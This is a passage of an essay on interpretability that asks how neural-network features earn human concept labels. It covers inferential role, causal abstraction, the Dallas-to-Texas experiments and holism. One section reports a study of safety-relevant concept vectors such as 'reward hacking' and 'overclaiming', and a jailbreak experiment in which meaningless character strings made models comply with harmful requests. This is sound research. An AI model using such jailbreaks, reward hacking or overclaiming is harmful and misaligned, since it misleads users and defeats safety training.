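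Finally, the researcher compares the results with those for close rivals of the label. The list therefore needs conclusions that separate the label from those rivals. Block points out that if only the inferences that hold by definition count, "cat" and "dog" may have the same role, since both imply "animal". Purring would separate them, but it is not part of the definition of a cat. Philosophers disagree about which inferences belong to a concept's meaning, and if all of them do, perhaps no two thinkers share a concept. "Widower" is an easier case because its definition already separates it from its rivals.

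### An invented example

Strictly, a bachelor is a man who has never married, so "widower" and "bachelor" don't imply each other. Both imply "unmarried man", which implies neither. Suppose the researcher has 60 conclusions. Twenty follow from all three descriptions, such as "Alex has no wife at present". Another 20 follow only from "widower", such as "Alex has been married", and the other 20 follow only from "bachelor", such as "Alex has never been married". The figures below are invented and show how many conclusions the network accepts.

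| Description of Alex | Follow from all three | Follow only from "widower" | Follow only from "bachelor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "widower" | 19 | 18 | 1 |
| "bachelor" | 19 | 1 | 17 |
| "unmarried man" | 20 | 3 | 4 |
| "dax", unaltered | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| "dax", with all activations from "widower" | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| "dax", with only the feature | 18 | 4 | 3 |

The feature supports the shared conclusions almost as well as the word "widower" does, but it hardly supports the conclusion that Alex has been married. Its results are closest to those for "unmarried man". In the control, copying all the activations from "widower" does produce the missing conclusions, so the activations at that word carry information about the earlier marriage that this feature lacks.

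Balanced accuracy, the measure used earlier for scoring labels, gives the same answer. If the label is "widower", the feature should support 40 of the conclusions and block the other 20. It supports 22 and blocks 17 correctly, so the score is ½ × (22/40 + 17/20) = 0.70. The score is 0.66 for "bachelor" and 0.86 for "unmarried man". Without the other labels' scores for comparison, 0.70 might have seemed moderately good. Counting correct answers would be a worse measure, because the unaltered "dax" gets 40 out of 60 right for "unmarried man", mostly by rejecting conclusions.

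A feature could also score well through association. Suppose a feature makes the network more likely to write about funerals. The network might then answer "yes" when asked whether Alex's wife has died, without treating Alex as a widower. The researcher can check for this with negation, by putting the feature into "Alex is not a dax". If the feature represents "widower", this should work like "Alex is not a widower", from which it doesn't follow that Alex's wife has died. A feature that only encourages talk of funerals would probably still do so here.

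The feature might instead represent the word. *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment* (2019) distinguishes the concept of a cat, which supports conclusions about cats, from the concept of the word "cat", which supports conclusions about what a speaker may be using the word for. A feature for the word "widower" might help the network say that the word describing Alex has seven letters. It might also be inactive after "Alex's wife died last year and he has not remarried", where a feature for the concept should be active. Checking such passages tests the other half of the inferential role, which is the reasons for applying the concept.

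### The nearest experiments

A limited literature search found no study that ran this whole test on a feature. The closest experiments cover parts of it.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes an experiment that concerns a fact rather than a concept. Meng and colleagues looked for where the language model GPT-J stores the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see which layers brought the answer back. Apart from the last layer, a middle layer mattered most. When they altered that layer, the model placed the tower in Rome, and some of its other answers changed to match. For example, it advised people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome.

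However, when researchers gave the altered model the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then Rome has the Eiffel Tower, so a model that represented the new fact should have completed both kinds of sentence correctly. This suggests that the alteration changed how the model continues certain sentences more than what it represents about the tower. The experiment shows why a substitution test needs to check inferences in both directions, although Meng and colleagues were not testing a feature's label and did not compare rival concepts.

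*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a test for one requirement of inference, that a concept stay the same each time it is used. For example, if turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "rabbits" expresses the same concept both times. The test requires a procedure that sorts a network's internal states into distinct types and puts every occurrence of a concept into the same type. A network could pass this test and still draw the wrong conclusion from the premises.

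The lack of a complete test is part of a wider gap. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), researchers have used interventions to show that a component is causally relevant without identifying its role in the computation. Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that Brandom's theory suits the way language models work, but they say further empirical research is needed to substantiate this.

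### Learning roles from text

The test is useful only if a network trained on text can have concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that it can, because text contains a lot of information about conceptual roles.

They were replying to a thought experiment by Bender and Koller. An octopus listens in on a conversation between two people on land and learns to use their words correctly. But it has never come across the things they talk about, and if it had to find a coconut, its skill with the word "coconut" would not help. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus lacks the meanings of the words, and that the same is true of a model trained only on text.

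Piantadosi and Hill object that this assumes reference determines meaning. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful, though no such machine could exist. Even for ordinary objects, people do not seem to rely on a stock of examples. A country could make its postage stamps out of clear glass, too small to see, or larger than a house. People would still call them stamps if they paid for them and attached them to letters to have the letters delivered. So the concept of a stamp depends on the concepts of payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards became a new way to pay, everyone could see that people could buy stamps with them.

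On this account, a model can learn such connections from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also hold that we can tell what a model's internal states mean only by examining how those states relate to each other, not from the model's architecture, training data or training objective. This claim conflicts with the view that a feature gets its content from what training selected it to do.

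Some of their evidence comes from studies of how models arrange words. In one, a model trained on text had recovered much of the structure of colour space. In another, researchers aligned the word representations of different languages well enough to translate between them, without giving the system any matching word pairs.

Evidence like this shows that the models had learned which words are similar, but similarity is a poor guide to inference. "Widow" and "widower" are similar in most respects, yet "Alex is a widow" implies that Alex is a woman, and "Alex is a widower" implies that Alex is a man. Piantadosi and Hill's examples of models answering questions and solving mathematical problems are more relevant, and models have become much better at both since 2022. But success at reasoning supports the claim that the model as a whole has concepts with inferential roles. It doesn't show which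 features, if any, have those roles.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects even the claim about the whole model. One of its arguments is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about an animal or about baseball, so the vector doesn't determine which one the word refers to. That is true of the vector that first enters the network, but in later layers the activations at "bat" also depend on the words before it. Researchers usually look for features in those later layers, so this argument does not rule out separate features for the animal and the baseball bat.

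### Twin Earth

A purely inferential theory faces a well-known objection from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and rivers is another substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Block adds a story in which his trousers are on fire, he reflects that water puts out fires, and he jumps into a swimming pool. His double on Twin Earth reasons in exactly the same way and jumps in too, but Block is thinking about H₂O and his double is thinking about XYZ.

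The objection also applies to networks. Suppose people on the two planets wrote the same books before anyone knew any chemistry. If researchers trained one network on each planet's books, in the same way and from the same random starting point, the networks would be identical. Each feature would pass or fail the same substitution tests in both networks, even though the word "water" referred to a different substance on each planet.

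Block replies that meaning has two factors. One is conceptual role, which is entirely inside the head, and the other connects what is in the head with things in the world. Block and his double share the internal factor but differ in the external one. "Cicero orates" and "Tully orates" share the external factor, since Cicero and Tully were the same man, but differ in the internal one, since a person who does not know this will draw different conclusions from the two sentences. Harman prefers not to divide meaning this way, and includes relations to things in the world in the conceptual role itself.

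If Block is right, a substitution test inside a network measures only the internal factor, and the reference has to come from something else, possibly the community whose text the network learned from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* discusses an example adapted from Mandelkern and Linzen, in which Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She had not heard of Peano before, and Gödel actually proved it. When she repeats the claim, she still says something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think that language models can refer to Peano for the same reason. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* replies that a speaker's intentions also matter, and that models lack the right kind of intentions.

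The objection is less serious for labelling features than it looks. Chalmers argues in *Twenty-First Excursus* that it does not affect every word, since "water" is open to Twin Earth cases but "zero" is not. Where the reference is uncertain, Chalmers suggests a description such as "the clear liquid around here", which explains the system's behaviour almost as well. A more practical difficulty is that the two factors may point to different concepts. If a feature responds to coffins but supports inferences about coffee, someone who accepts both factors still has to decide which should determine the label.

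### From concepts to propositions

An inference needs a premise that can be true or false, such as the proposition that Alex is a widower, so nothing follows from the concept "widower" on its own. This is a problem for the whole approach because a feature may encode a concept without encoding any proposition that contains it.

Chalmers calls the search for a network's concepts conceptual interpretability. He recommends propositional interpretability, which would also identify the propositions a network represents and its attitude to each, such as whether it is a belief or a goal. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". If it represents that a war has broken out, it matters a good deal whether it believes this or is trying to bring it about.

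Chalmers thinks that sparse autoencoders are better at finding concepts than at finding propositions, but doubts that everything they find is a concept. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model is being sycophantic, but a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. An inferential test could help here, because a feature that represents the concept should help the model draw conclusions about a flatterer in a story, and not only make the model flatter people.

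Some experiments suggest that networks do combine concepts. Feng and colleagues studied texts such as "Bob lives in Peru" and "Alice lives in Laos". They found that the activations for a name or a country were roughly the sum of two parts, one for the word and one that worked as a tag:

Bob + tag 1, Peru + tag 1, Alice + tag 2, Laos + tag 2

A set of probes could read off the words, match the tags and recover the proposition that Bob lives in Peru. Chalmers considers this a suggestive step towards propositional interpretability.

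In the unfinished draft *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, Tsvetkov argues that the result is weaker than it sounds. On this view, Bob and Peru have separate representations that share a tag, like two files with the same folder label, and it is the probe that combines them into a proposition. No part stands for "lives in". Tsvetkov contrasts this with structural binding, in which the network would form a single representation with all the concepts as its parts.

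Chalmers also appeals to experiments on a network trained on the board game Othello. When researchers changed the activations so that a probe classified a black piece on a certain square as white, the network made moves that suited a white piece. Tsvetkov accepts that such interventions can show that the network uses the information. But the network might store the colour and the square separately and connect them through learned associations. It would then still have no single representation of the proposition that a white piece is on that square.

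This is a reasonable objection to claims that researchers have found propositions inside networks. It is a weaker objection to the substitution test, which does not require a feature to be a proposition. The word "widower" is not a proposition either, but on Brandom's account it has content because it affects which inferences the sentences containing it support. A feature could have the same effect. The network must still track whom the feature applies to, but tags like those Feng and colleagues found might be enough, as long as later layers use them correctly.

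A researcher can test this with a sentence about two people, such as "Alex is a dax and Robin is a dax", by inserting the supposed widower feature only at the first "dax". The network should then infer that Alex's wife has died, but not that Robin's has. If it infers this about both, the feature has introduced the topic of dead wives without attaching it to either person. Moving the feature to the second "dax" should reverse the result.

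## The view that a feature represents what the network uses it for

On the third view, a feature represents a concept only if the network uses it as that concept. Suppose a feature is active on every text about coffee and on nothing else, but the network would behave in exactly the same way without it. A researcher could use this feature to find texts about coffee, but on this view it does not represent coffee for the network, because the network does not use it.

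This view overlaps with the inferential one, since drawing conclusions is one way to use a concept. But a network can also use a feature to classify an image, choose a verb form or add numbers, and these uses need not involve conclusions that anyone could put into words.

The main argument for the view is that people attribute representations to a system to explain what it does. If the network would have given the same answer without the feature, the feature does not help explain the answer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore treats decodability and use as separate claims.

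Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. It is active on descriptions of the bridge in many languages and on pictures of it, and it is most active only when the bridge is present. They note that a sceptic could still argue that even a very specific correlation doesn't show that the feature is about the bridge, because a model has to compress text to predict it well, and efficient compression produces internal variables that correlate with things in the world.

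Supporters of this view find an intervention more persuasive. Researchers at Anthropic held a model's Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The unaltered model said it had none, but the altered one said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature can push the output towards the bridge. However, the model never reaches such a state by itself, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how it uses the feature in ordinary text.

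### Freiesleben's two conditions

Ronge and colleagues took their definition from Freiesleben's *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). It sets two conditions for a part of a model to represent a concept. The first is coactivation, which means that the part is active on instances of the concept. The second is functional role, which means that removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions.

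For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer solve ordinary addition problems when that part is removed. Freiesleben expects most real cases to meet these conditions only approximately.

Freiesleben applies them to earlier research that had matched single units in image classifiers with concepts such as "airplane". The researchers took the region of an image where a unit was active and the region that people had marked as an airplane, then divided the area they shared by the total area they covered. They counted anything above 0.04 as a match. Two 100-pixel regions that shared only eight pixels would pass, since 8/192 is about 0.042. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced performance on the affected class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

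Freiesleben concludes that these units probably don't represent the concepts. That seems right for each unit taken alone, but the other 36 airplane units may have made up for the loss of one. Freiesleben suspects that removing all 37 would also do little harm, which would be stronger evidence that they don't represent the concept. Even then, the network might store the concept across many units, a possibility Freiesleben leaves open.

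Applying the second condition also requires a way to tell which concept's role has changed. If removing a unit makes a classifier worse at recognising airplanes, the unit may represent airplanes, but removing it would have the same effect if it represented the shiny tube with horizontal bars from the earlier example.

### Testing for information and use

Harding's three conditions, described earlier, were information, use and the possibility of error. The paper also turns them into tests.

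For information, the test is a probe. Suppose that half of the nouns in some set of sentences are singular and half are plural. Before looking at the activations, a researcher has one bit of uncertainty about each noun. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activations, the information they carry is

I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*)

where H(*Z*) is the uncertainty beforehand and H(*Z* | *h*) is what remains once the activations are known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. So if the probe has an average loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences, the activations carry about 0.8 bits or more.

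To test for use, the researcher reduces this information, leaves the activations otherwise unchanged and checks whether the system gets worse at its task. One of Harding's examples is BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. In "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT should assign a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave". It may do this by representing whether each noun is singular or plural, along with the grammar that makes "man" the subject. If so, removing the information about number should make the two verb forms about equally probable.

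Removing the information is hard because nobody knows how the later layers read it. An intervention might stop one probe from detecting the information but leave it in a form that the network can still use. Harding therefore requires the intervention to make every plausible probe less certain. For example, a probe that gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 and "plural" 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. If the intervention changes both probabilities to 0.5, the uncertainty rises to one bit. Harding suggests that plausible probes might have to be linear and no larger than necessary, but regards the full list of requirements as an open problem.

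The intervention must also leave other grammatical information intact. If it damages the information about which noun is the subject, BERT may predict the wrong verb form for that reason, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the error to the loss of number information.

Harding's test covers one task at a time. *Representation in large language models* objects that building the task into the definition makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful in explanations. The objection has some force because people expect a feature for plural nouns to matter in more than one task, but a researcher can answer it by repeating the test on several tasks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) applies a similar test to beliefs. If a model's answers get worse as its supposed belief becomes less accurate, this is evidence that the model uses the belief.

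### Swapping a partial sum

Removing a state shows at most that the network depended on it. A more informative test is to predict what the network will do when the state takes a different value. In causal abstraction, the researcher gets such predictions by writing down a simple algorithm and matching its steps with parts of the network, then checks whether changing a step has the same effect as changing the matching part.

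Suppose a network adds three numbers, *A*, *B* and *C*. The proposed algorithm first computes the partial sum *S* = *A* + *B* and then the answer, *S* + *C*. The researcher suspects that a certain state in a middle layer holds *S*.

The network first adds 1, 2 and 3 and answers 6. It then adds 4, 6 and 9 and answers 19. Now the researcher runs it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but overwrites the suspected state with its value from the second run. According to the algorithm, *S* is now 10 and *C* is still 3, so the network should answer 13. Other hypotheses about the state predict other answers:

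| What the state holds | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| The first number | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The second number | 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 |
| The sum of the first two | 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 |
| The sum of the last two | 1 + 6 + 9 = 16 |
| The sum of all three | 4 + 6 + 9 = 19 |

Researchers call this kind of patching an interchange intervention. One swap could give the right answer by luck, so researchers repeat it with many pairs of inputs. If 930 out of 1,000 swaps give the answer that the algorithm predicts, the interchange intervention accuracy is 93%. (A swap can also give the predicted answer by a route that the network doesn't normally use.)

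Geiger and colleagues express the general requirement as

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(ᵢ))

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, *i* is an intervention on the network and ω(*i*) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's values. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as making the matching intervention on the algorithm and running that. In the example, both give 13.

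A variable such as *S* rarely has its own neurons. When researchers trained networks on the task with two shapes and two faces described earlier, they could not match the algorithm to sets of neurons. They succeeded after rotating the activation space, which let them swap the activity along chosen directions and leave the rest unchanged. A method called distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training it so that the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

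Swaps of this kind can't rule out every rival hypothesis. The network would also answer 13 if the state held 4 and 6 separately and a later layer added them. To distinguish this from a state that holds only the sum, the researcher needs another task, such as naming the first number. If the network can only add, its answers will be the same either way, so the use view gives little reason to prefer one description to the other.

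### How content passes to the network

A successful match shows that the network works like the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues explain how such a match could also give a part of the network its content. In the task with shapes and faces, the algorithm checks the shapes, then the faces, and then whether the two results agree. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and the output already have content, for example that two of the inputs stand for the expressions on the faces.

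The variable for the second check is 1 if those two inputs are equal and 0 if they are not, and the final answer depends on it. Because of this role in the algorithm, the variable represents that the two faces have the same expression. A part of the network that matches the variable therefore represents the same thing.

They illustrate the match with a tiny network built by hand. Let a smile be 1 and a frown 0, and call the two faces *x* and *y*. Two neurons compute

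max(0, *x* − *y*) and max(0, *y* − *x*)

If the faces match, both neurons are at 0. A smile followed by a frown gives (1, 0), and a frown followed by a smile gives (0, 1). It takes both neurons to represent whether the faces match, because the first is also at 0 for a frown followed by a smile.

Now suppose that both the shapes and the faces match, so the correct answer is "yes". If the researcher overwrites the two neurons with (1, 0), the answer should change to "no", although the faces in the input still match. On this account, the network now misrepresents the faces as different.

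The account takes for granted what the inputs represent. If the inputs were arrows pointing up or down, the same two neurons would represent whether the arrows point the same way. So causal abstraction can explain how a network gets from "smile" and "frown" to "same expression", but it doesn't explain why an input represents a smile.

### From Dallas to Sacramento

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital.

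The researchers found features for Texas that were active while the model computed the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", although the question still mentioned Dallas. The two-step algorithm predicts this result, and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain it.

The swap alone does not show that the second set of features represents California, because those features might only make the model more likely to write "Sacramento". Asking about the state's largest city would help distinguish these possibilities, since features that represent California should lead the model to answer "Los Angeles".

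In *ADAG* (2026), software sorted the Llama 3.1 8B features involved in the Dallas question into clusters, labelled the clusters and steered each one in turn. When it steered the cluster labelled "capital city first token", the model gave "Texas" a probability of 93.4% as the next word. The model thus seems to represent the state and the request for its capital in partly separate features, and to output the state if the request is lost. Steering the "Dallas Texas" cluster reduced the probability of "Austin" to 52.7%, with "Oklahoma" next at 22.1%. Many other clusters had labels about other states and their capitals but hardly affected the output, so a sensible label did not guarantee that the model was using the features.

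*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) extended the test to 100 questions, half about US states and half about countries. An automatic procedure found a group of features for the unmentioned state or country for 97 of the questions. Suppressing the group made the right answer less probable, and doubling its activity made the right answer more probable, even when the model had originally answered wrongly. The Dallas result is therefore not an isolated success, though changing the strength of a group is a weaker test than replacing Texas with California.

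### An early set of tests

In 2022, researchers had more trouble showing that a network used the concepts they could find in it. Lovering and Pavlick's *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* used artificial images made from eight simple, or "atomic", concepts: three layouts (horizontal, vertical and ring), three shapes (rectangle, oval and polygon) and two outlines (clean and fuzzy). Combining one of each kind gives 18 classes of image. The study put five image networks through four tests.

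The first was grounding, which required the networks' answers to depend on the right visible properties. The networks named the classes correctly about 98% of the time. When colour almost perfectly predicted the class in the training images, accuracy fell on images where colour no longer helped. Networks pretrained on other images were still right about 75% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

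The second test, reuse, checked whether a probe that had learned to recognise "vertical" in some classes could also recognise it in others. Accuracy was well above chance, at around 75% even when the probe had seen only one class for each concept. The third test, modularity, removed one property from the activations and checked whether probes could still read the others. All the networks largely passed, though in the harder version removing one property somewhat damaged the others.

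The fourth test was whether the concepts affected the answers. With layout removed, a network naming a class should have had to guess the layout but still got the shape and outline right. All five networks failed this test. They still got the removed property right far more often than chance, and removing more directions harmed their performance on every property.

One interpretation is that the system did not use the layout that a probe could read. Another is that it relied on information that was left after the deletion, since the removal method deleted only linear information and the main results come from deleting a single direction. Lovering and Pavlick say that they cannot tell whether the representation or the method was at fault.

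Lovering and Pavlick also considered whether the networks combined simple concepts into classes from one layer to the next. The networks recognised shapes, layouts and outlines before they recognised the classes. If a network does combine concepts this way, then when it mistakes an oval for a rectangle, it should also choose the matching rectangular class. But in most of the networks, the two kinds of mistake seldom agreed before the last layer. Lovering and Pavlick regard this as inconclusive too, because the mistakes would also disagree if both classifiers were guessing.

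### Probing and steering 1,036 concepts

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) later tested concepts on a much larger scale in *From Stories to Features*. They built vectors for 1,036 concepts relevant to AI safety and checked them by both probing and steering. They defined each concept by contrast with an opposite, such as "genuine goal pursuit" with "reward hacking", which means getting credit for a task without really doing it.

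For each concept and its opposite, two language models wrote 1,000 stories showing the concept and 1,000 matched stories showing the opposite in the same settings. The concept's vector is the average activation for the first set minus the average for the second, so whatever the two sets share should cancel out.

The probing test searched 128,000 real conversations and 128,000 passages of web text for activations that pointed strongly in each vector's direction. Another model then judged whether the words at those activations expressed the vector's concept. In all three model families, every vector had at least one confirmed example, and between 920 and 953 had at least 64. Because the judge saw only the top candidates from a very large collection, the result shows that the vectors can be used to find their concepts in ordinary text, but not how often they respond to something else.

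The steering test covered 1,035 of the pairs. They added the vectors to the models' activations while the models answered neutral prompts. A judge gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, staying relevant and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. At the best settings, the average final score was between 1.18 and 1.27, depending on the model. When one prompt asked a model to argue for its own merits, steering towards "overclaiming" made it call itself "the ultimate genius".

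Steering shows that adding a vector can produce behaviour that fits the concept, but not that the model normally relies on that vector. An experiment with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get round a model's safety training, comes closer to showing this reliance. Scherbakov and colleagues added strings of apparently meaningless characters to harmful requests to make the models comply. The strings shifted the activations towards directions such as "harmful-content generation" before the models had written anything.

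Steering against these directions reduced Qwen3-8B's average harmfulness score from 0.527 to 0.079, while random directions reduced it only to 0.377. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 0.340 to 0.201, compared with 0.332 for random directions. The shift therefore probably helped make the models comply. Which concept each vector represents is less certain, and Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a strong reading may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

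### The triviality objection

All these tests depend on how the researcher matches the network with a concept or an algorithm. The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that simple theories of when a physical system implements a computation are trivial, because a loose enough match lets the system implement almost any computation. Causal abstraction seemed to avoid this problem by requiring the match to hold under interventions too.

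*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this requirement is not enough. If the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs that task, under a few assumptions. The possible inputs must form a list, which may be infinite. Every layer must keep enough information to tell any two inputs apart, and each possible output must be producible by some setting of that layer's activations. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm.

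In the addition example, suppose no part of the network holds the sum of the first two numbers. The activations still contain enough information to identify all three numbers, so a complicated mapping can recover them, add the first two itself and label the result *S*. When the researcher swaps *S*, the mapping can calculate that the answer should be 13 and choose activations that make the network output 13. The swap then works perfectly even though the mapping did the arithmetic.

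Experiments confirmed that this problem occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues had language models complete sentences. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, recording whether the giver was the first or the second person named. With a complex non-linear mapping, every swap gave the predicted result, even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

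### Restricting the mapping and testing it on new inputs

One reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tracked through training, the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's performance on the task, and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. A separate reason to favour linear mappings is that later layers can easily read information that a linear function can decode.

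A linear mapping can still do part of the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Suppose the network stores 1 and 2 along separate directions and adds them later. A rotation can pick out the direction along which their sum varies. If the researcher sets the sum to 10 and leaves the difference as it was, the stored numbers become 4.5 and 5.5, and the network answers 13. Linear mappings may also miss real structure. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that stored each symbol as a direction and encoded its position in the size of the activation. They knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model.

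Sutter and colleagues call it a dilemma that an unrestricted mapping proves nothing, while a linear one assumes that the network stores information linearly. They advise researchers to use linear mappings when there is reason to think the features are linear.

Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that fits under some mapping, however complicated, but they deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does. A good explanation should predict behaviour in new cases. For example, a child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair should also be able to solve it with shapes and arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. They conclude that a state's causal role alone is not enough for the kind of representation that supports such predictions.

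Some evidence suggests that the approach works for networks. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which Huang and colleagues used linear mappings to locate the variables in a model's algorithm. Locating them helped predict whether the model would succeed on variants of its task, such as judging whether a price falls within a range when the currency changes from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

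The new inputs have to be different enough from the original ones. The perfect scores for random networks were on sentences outside the mapping's training data, but those sentences used names from that data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy was low. A comparable test of the Texas features would use cities and questions that were not used to find those features.

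## The view that there may be no single human concept to find

A feature may respond to coffee, support inferences about coffee or help a network answer questions about coffee, and people disagree about which of these would make "coffee" the right label. Sceptics doubt that a feature must have a correct human label. They have several arguments, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

### If every inference matters

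Anyone who ties a concept to its inferences has to decide which inferences are part of the concept. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argue in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* that once some are included, it is hard to avoid including them all. The view that all of them are included, called holism, has strange consequences. If two people disagree about anything, they have no belief in common, because each belief gets its content from all the others. Nobody can contradict anyone else, or even change their own mind, since the old belief and the new one would contain different concepts.

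Any network will differ from every person in some of its inferences. So if holism is true, no feature in any network represents exactly what a person means by "coffee".

Fodor and Lepore treat these consequences as a reason to reject inferential theories of meaning. According to Jacob's *Coping with informational atomism* (2020), Fodor thought holism threatened the idea that psychology has laws and led to relativism.

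Fodor and Lepore's second objection is about how concepts combine. Suppose there are 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things. Ten things are both, and nine of those ten are dangerous, while everything else is harmless. Then 0.9% of cows and 0.9% of brown things are dangerous, but 90% of brown cows are. Someone who knows this will infer danger from "brown cow", and this inference comes from knowledge of brown cows, not from "brown" and "cow" separately. But the meaning of "brown cow" does come from the meanings of its two words and how they are joined. They conclude that meaning can't be inferential role.

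One reply is to count only inferences that hold by definition, such as the one from "brown cow" to "brown animal", but Quine denied that there is a principled way to identify them. *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (Pessin, 1995) accepts holism and argues that its problems arise in principle but can be avoided in practice.

### Is similarity enough?

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that concepts need only be similar. In his theory, each concept has a position in a space, and concepts that are closer together are more similar. In a space for faces, for example, one dimension might be nose width.

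Fodor and Lepore (1999) object in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that this works only if two people's spaces have the same dimensions. Suppose one person thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. Only the first person's space has a dimension for distance from Guadalajara, so Churchland's theory doesn't determine how similar their concepts of Nebraska are.

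Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed an answer to an earlier version of this objection. They ignore the dimensions and compare only the distances between each network's states. In an invented example, one network has two neurons in its middle layer and puts red, yellow and blue at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), which are 3, 4 and 5 apart. Another has three neurons in its middle layer and puts the colours at (1, 1, 1), (1, 7, 1) and (1, 1, 9), which are 6, 8 and 10 apart. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, even though the networks have different numbers of dimensions.

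Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they likened to the sensory systems of different species. Three encodings used measurements of light at different wavelengths, and the fourth numbered the samples in order of colour. For each network, Laakso and Cottrell calculated the distance between the states produced by the two samples in each of the 196,251 pairs. They then correlated these distances with those from other networks.

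Networks with the same encoding had correlations above 0.87, and those with different encodings of the measurements had correlations above 0.8, though two of those three encodings were already almost perfectly correlated with each other. In a second experiment, the middle layers had between three and ten neurons, and networks of different sizes that shared an encoding had an average correlation of 0.934. The correlation between networks trained on measurements and networks trained on the numbering was only about 0.3, although both kinds sorted the same colours. Laakso and Cottrell think the most likely cause was that they trained the networks for less time than in the first experiment.

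Churchland considered this work a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore reply that it answers a different question, because the dimensions of a network's activation space are neurons, whereas the dimensions that matter for meaning are properties such as the width of a nose. They imagine a person who classifies things only as hard or soft, black or white, and heavy or light. A second person agrees with the first about rocks on all three dimensions, but also thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. Their spaces match perfectly on the shared dimensions, but it is doubtful that their concepts of a rock are similar.

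In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that many of Fodor and Lepore's objections also apply to Representational Similarity Analysis, a popular neuroscience method that compares distances in much the same way. They show how it can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about how a system works. There are also many rival measures of similarity, and according to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, what makes two neural systems alike is still an open question.

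Even a good measure of similarity might not be enough, because it matters how two things are similar. Fodor and Lepore point out that a zircon is similar to a diamond, but someone who wants a diamond won't be happy with a zircon. The supposed widower feature in the earlier example was similar to the concept of a widower, but it hardly supported the conclusion that Alex had been married. A claim of similarity is more useful if it lists the inferences the feature and the concept must agree on.

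No experiment can refute holism if it is only a decision about when to call two concepts the same. But holism also suggests that a change in one belief should affect every concept, which researchers could test by training a network on one new fact about Nebraska and then repeating the substitution tests with its old Nebraska feature. If the feature still supported the same conclusions, except those that depend on the new fact, there would be little reason to say that the network had acquired a different concept. The similarity reply would be weaker if two networks had highly correlated distances but produced different conclusions about the same things.

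### Readings that the available tests cannot separate

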